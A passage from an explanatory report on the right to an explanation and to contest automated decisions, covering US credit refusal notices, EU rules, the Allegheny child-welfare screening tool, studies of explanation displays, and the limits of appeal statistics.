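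The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), as summarized by Venable (2023), the CFPB advised that the duty applies equally to "black-box" models, including those the lender doesn't understand well enough to comply. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on the sample form's checklist of standard reasons if those reasons weren't accurate and specific. For example, a lender whose model marked someone down for where they shop couldn't just tick a box about income.

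Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty instead of resolving it.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026.

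The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it still applies. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a 2025 article from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal notice criticises one of them, about fees for account information, and says that many others went beyond the law, so the article goes slightly too far in saying that the notice doesn't question the content of any. But the notice doesn't single out either circular on credit refusals. Applicants have mainly lost a clear official statement to cite and a federal agency keen to enforce it. State authorities and other federal regulators can still act.

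### What a notice leaves out

In the loan example, a US notice might list length of employment, debt ratio and income as the principal reasons. The applicant would learn which parts of the file to check. The notice wouldn't have to state that the model was only 65% confident, that a debt ratio of 29 would have been enough, or which average applicant the bank used for comparison. It might not even state whether a value was too high or too low, since the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

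An applicant whose debt ratio was recorded wrongly would therefore have a clue to the error but wouldn't see the recorded figure. An applicant who wanted to qualify next year would know which factors counted against them but not how much those factors had to change. In tests by Cheon and colleagues, many such lists of reasons included no factor that could reverse the refusal by itself.

The European rules ask for more, but they don't expressly require these details either:

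| Rule | Main condition | Explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk AI system | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | Not in Article 86 |
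| US credit law | Refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons | Not as part of this duty |

The directive's reference to the "risks" of automated processing may be the best basis for requiring lenders to disclose confidence scores. An applicant could argue that the chance of a wrong prediction is one of those risks, and that the lender should explain it. A lender could answer that a general warning about errors is enough, and the wording supports either view.

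### From an explanation to a reversal

CK won her case for an explanation in October 2019. More than five years later, the CJEU ruled on what that explanation had to contain and left the Vienna court to apply the ruling. None of these proceedings was about whether she could afford €10 a month. Even if she won completely, she would get only the information she needed to start contesting the refusal.

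Few people would go to such lengths over a phone contract, so court cases are a poor guide to how other refusals are handled. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants, and one applicant from each sues. The first bank reverses 600 of its mistakes after a phone call and a corrected payslip, while the second reverses five. Court records would not show this difference, because they leave out the people who got a quick correction and those who gave up.

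To find out how often the new rights work, researchers would need to know how many people ask for an explanation, how many then request a review, and how many refusals the lender reverses. They would also need an independent check of which refusals were wrong, since a lender could reverse few decisions either because it makes few mistakes or because it defends the ones it makes. Article 18 of the credit directive requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used, but it doesn't require them to publish the number or outcomes of their reviews.

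## Observations and interviews where models are in use

In August 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its staff a risk score. When a teacher or relative calls about a child, a call screener looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor usually makes the final decision. A fault in the tool gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to wrong scores when making real decisions.

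### Wrong scores on a hotline

The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the program could score a family as if parts of its history didn't exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close. The researchers excluded calls without a score and calls on which staff had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which left 11,802 calls.

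The program also marked the riskiest calls as "mandatory" investigations. Despite the name, staff could decline to investigate these if a supervisor approved.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls marked mandatory | 66% |
| Calls marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls that should have had the mandatory mark, they investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and made a clear correction only at the top of the scale. The 57% also includes families that staff would have investigated without the mark. Overall, staff investigated around 45% of calls both before and after they started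 using the program.

The investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for overriding the low scores. When social workers investigated a call whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, they opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. Nobody knows what they would have found in the families they didn't visit.

In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the one the model would have given with the right data. Staff could detect such an error because they could open another system that had the right data. It is harder to tell when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular child, and the comparison of scores doesn't test whether staff could do that.

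### Why the fault can't test a display

Screeners had heard the call, could read the family's records and had learned to decide without a score. They also needed approval to ignore a mandatory mark. Any of these factors could have affected how often they followed a wrong score, but the researchers couldn't vary them one at a time. All the staff saw a score with no explanation, so the researchers couldn't compare them with a group that saw a different display.

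De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the model's inputs might have helped staff spot the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the list and stop opening the original records. The experiments with clinicians and a biased model suggest that it is far from certain staff would have spotted the zeros.

The researchers also wondered whether people who had never worked without the score would do as well. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. Four of the screeners had never done the job without the program, but the study didn't measure whether they caught fewer errors than the others.

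It did find that staff's reliance on the score depended on more than how accurate it seemed. They also considered information about the family that the model lacked, and they felt pressure from their employer. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, says that screeners can always use the score as one part of a broader judgment. But staff said that the county's performance measures discouraged them from disagreeing with it "too often". A screener who follows a doubtful score for this reason may fully understand it, and a better explanation wouldn't remove the pressure.

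### Which displays screeners found helpful

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors to design displays for a similar model that their Colorado county was introducing. Thirteen screeners then tried the displays on descriptions of real past referrals, combined with simulated data. They completed 73 case analyses and said after each one which displays had helped.

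| Display | Found helpful |
|---|---|
| How much each factor added to or took from this score | 91.8% |
| What past cases with the same score looked like, and how many led to a child's removal | 20.5% |
| A "sandbox" for changing facts and seeing the new score | 16.4% |
| How important each factor is to the model in general | 0% |

Screeners clearly preferred factor contributions, which resemble the lists they normally make of what puts a child at risk and what protects the child. But factor contributions were also the default page, which may have given them an advantage. The study recorded what screeners found helpful but didn't check whether their decisions improved. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its predictions matched their own judgment, which is a poor way to catch mistakes that they and the model both make.

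The researchers had designed a fifth display, which showed similar past cases, but dropped it before the trial. Screeners told them that the profession discourages judging a family by another that seems similar, because this can introduce bias or make a prediction self-fulfilling. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny staff were also uncomfortable with comparisons to past cases and with statistical ideas of uncertainty. This is also a problem for confidence scores, because a calibrated score describes a group of similar cases.

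In that study, 12 screeners and supervisors discussed ten possible changes to the program, though not everyone saw every idea. Six of eight liked a display that put the factors the model had used next to relevant ones it couldn't use. All eight who saw a sketch of a feature for adding and removing information expected it to help them.

The last result seems to contradict the low rating for the sandbox in Colorado. One difference is that the Colorado screeners had tried a working version on several cases, while the Allegheny staff were imagining how they would use a sketch. The Allegheny staff also wanted to remove people who no longer mattered to the child's safety, such as dead relatives, whom the county's rules made them include in the calculation. This would correct the information the model uses about the family, whereas people usually use what-if queries to explore hypothetical changes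 to the facts.

Staff also wanted more detail than a list of factors provides. In one example, a call was the mother's fourth referral. A screener pointed out that all four might concern the same incident, or come from people reporting each other in a feud. Even if the count was correct, the screener would have to read the reports to judge the child's safety.

### A counterfactual about a family's past

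Suppose a screener reads that a family's score would have been 12, not 18, if the mother had had one earlier referral instead of four. This may be true of the model, but the screener has to decide whether the child may be in danger now, and the counterfactual contains no new information about that. Nobody can undo three referrals, and the screener isn't trying to lower the family's score.

The model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years, while screeners are often concerned with harm in the coming days or months. All five Allegheny staff who discussed this difference with Kawakami and colleagues recognised it from their work. A counterfactual can therefore explain exactly what would have changed the two-year prediction without helping the screener make the current decision.

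Colorado screeners had hoped that what-if queries would show how to reduce a child's risk. The model can't show this because it hasn't learned what causes what. Suppose it gives higher scores to families in which a parent uses mental health services. A what-if query would then show a lower score without the services, and a careless reader might conclude that the parent should stop treatment. After seeing the sandbox, screeners worried that people would mistake its results for advice. They thought it would be more useful in supervision, when someone later reviews the model's predictions and the staff's decisions.

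A counterfactual about the past can help when the screener has a reason to doubt a fact. If the screener already knows that three of the four referrals came from a feuding neighbour, a score of 12 without them shows how much those referrals affect the score.

### Therapists who can question their ratings

In an early attempt to design for contestation, Hirsch and colleagues worked on a tool that automatically assesses how well a therapist conducts a counselling session. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes the aim of this approach as letting expert users explore a system and give it feedback so that it makes better decisions. Therapists could question the tool's judgment of their own work. They are unusually well placed to do so because they can compare the assessment with what they and the client said.

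In a later evaluation, 21 providers submitted ten-minute practice sessions. More than 80% found the tool easy to use and intended to adopt it, according to *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*. Those figures measure acceptance but don't show how often therapists disagreed with an assessment, or whether anyone changed it when they did.

Giving feedback to a model is also different from appealing a decision. If an employer used a model's bad assessment to deny a therapist a promotion, correcting the model wouldn't reverse that decision. *Designing for Contestation* argues that people affected by a decision need enough information to challenge it and a working appeal process, and that they may not need to interact with the system.

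### Reasons and evidence instead of weights

In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons and colleagues analysed submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they treated it as a way to protect individuals against a more powerful decision-maker. Most wanted people to be able to contest AI decisions through the same process as human decisions, with an emphasis on review by a person. People who respond to a government consultation may want different things from people who have just received a refusal.

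In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read an invented letter from their city saying that their rental was illegal and threatening a fine of up to €21,750. The letter mentioned an AI system based on one that Amsterdam had planned but hadn't put into use by January 2024.

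Participants also got a list of feature contributions. The largest were the street code (+3.87) and whether the person who reported them was anonymous (+2.5). Participants wanted to know why the city had singled them out and what they had done wrong, which the list didn't show. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

What they could do about the letter depended on their situation:

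- Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city gave its reasons and evidence.
- Someone with a licence could show it.
- Someone who had never rented out the property would have to prove that nothing had happened.

The third person has the most to contest but the least evidence to offer. A counterfactual based on the street code would make this worse, since the person would learn only that the system might not have flagged the same home on another street. The city's evidence of a rental, such as an advertisement or a booking, would give the person something to dispute. Some participants began to question the system itself, mainly in this third situation.

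Participants with little knowledge of AI mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, because they weren't sure how they would use the information. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question how developers had built the system. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party to help them. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes shouldn't be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

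The participants were reacting to an imaginary fine. They had a home to rent out, and nine had a background in computer science or engineering. People with less money and less experience of official letters may face different obstacles.

### Time, fear and somebody to help

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people seeking land in rural India or affordable housing near Boston. The researchers spoke to 29 people in India, including 20 applicants, and 15 in the United States, including six applicants. The others were officials, lawyers, case managers and people working for a local charity. The offices didn't use algorithms for these decisions, so the study shows what people face before anyone adds a model.

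Families in India who applied for a land deed spent money on travel and photocopies and lost pay. Officials asked for bribes or claimed that they had never received an application. Some applicants went to the responsible office several times and still couldn't find out how to apply. Women in one village said they couldn't speak well or bravely enough to face officials alone. Residents of one village believed that a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election.

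US applicants had a formal right to appeal, but they generally had only ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One woman had been checking on her application for about a decade when she found that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply.

Another woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, didn't want to appeal when the authority refused her priority status, because she didn't want to cause trouble. Her case manager, who understood the refusal and knew what to do about it, explained the options and guided her through an appeal. She won, but she still didn't understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she wouldn't appeal again.

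Sometimes people understood a rule but needed an exception to it. A group of Indian women whose husbands had disappeared couldn't get widows' benefits without a death certificate. The counterfactual explanation "With a death certificate, you would have been accepted" would have been true for each of them but useless. They went to the district office together, drew press attention and got their benefit cards immediately.

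Helpers can also do the testing that an individual can't. When a US lawyer was preparing a case against a program that landlords used to screen tenants, housing organisations helped the lawyer's side find people the program had rejected and test which applications it would accept. These helpers resemble the case workers that Huang and Grote propose, except that they first had to find the people who had been refused. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface that would let the counsellors understand and challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud.

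A US housing official said that most local legal services focused on keeping people in their homes, and that fewer helped people whose applications had failed. An explanation that only a lawyer or counsellor can use may therefore go unused.

### What successful appeals can't show

None of these studies counts how many people appeal automated decisions or how many succeed. Such figures would be useful, but they are easy to misread. If 80% of appeals succeed, it is tempting to conclude that most refusals are wrong. Here are two invented agencies whose reviewers always reach the right answer:

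| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 100 | 40 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 25 | 160 |
| Successful appeals | 80% | 20% |
| Actual error rate | 10% | 40% |

Agency B makes four times as many mistakes as agency A, but appeals against its decisions succeed far less often. At agency A, most people who appeal have a good case, perhaps because a lawyer has told them so. At agency B, most people with a good case don't appeal, because they are afraid, miss the deadline or don't know that they can.

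We can learn very little about agency A's other 9,875 refusals from its 125 appeals alone. The error rate across all 10,000 refusals could be anywhere from 1%, since 100 appeals succeeded, to 99.75%, since 25 failed.

People can also file few appeals for many reasons. The woman from El Salvador wouldn't appeal a second time even though she had won her first appeal, but an agency may cite a low number of appeals as a sign that people are satisfied.

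Real reviewers make mistakes too. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the information available. An applicant may win an appeal by providing a payslip the bank had never seen. Another may have an equally good case and lose because nobody explained which document to bring.

To estimate the error rate, an agency would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of all its refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If the reviewers found mistakes in 40 of 400 refusals, the error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%, assuming the reviewers were right. They would need to contact the applicants as well as read the files, because a wrong debt ratio can look normal in the file.
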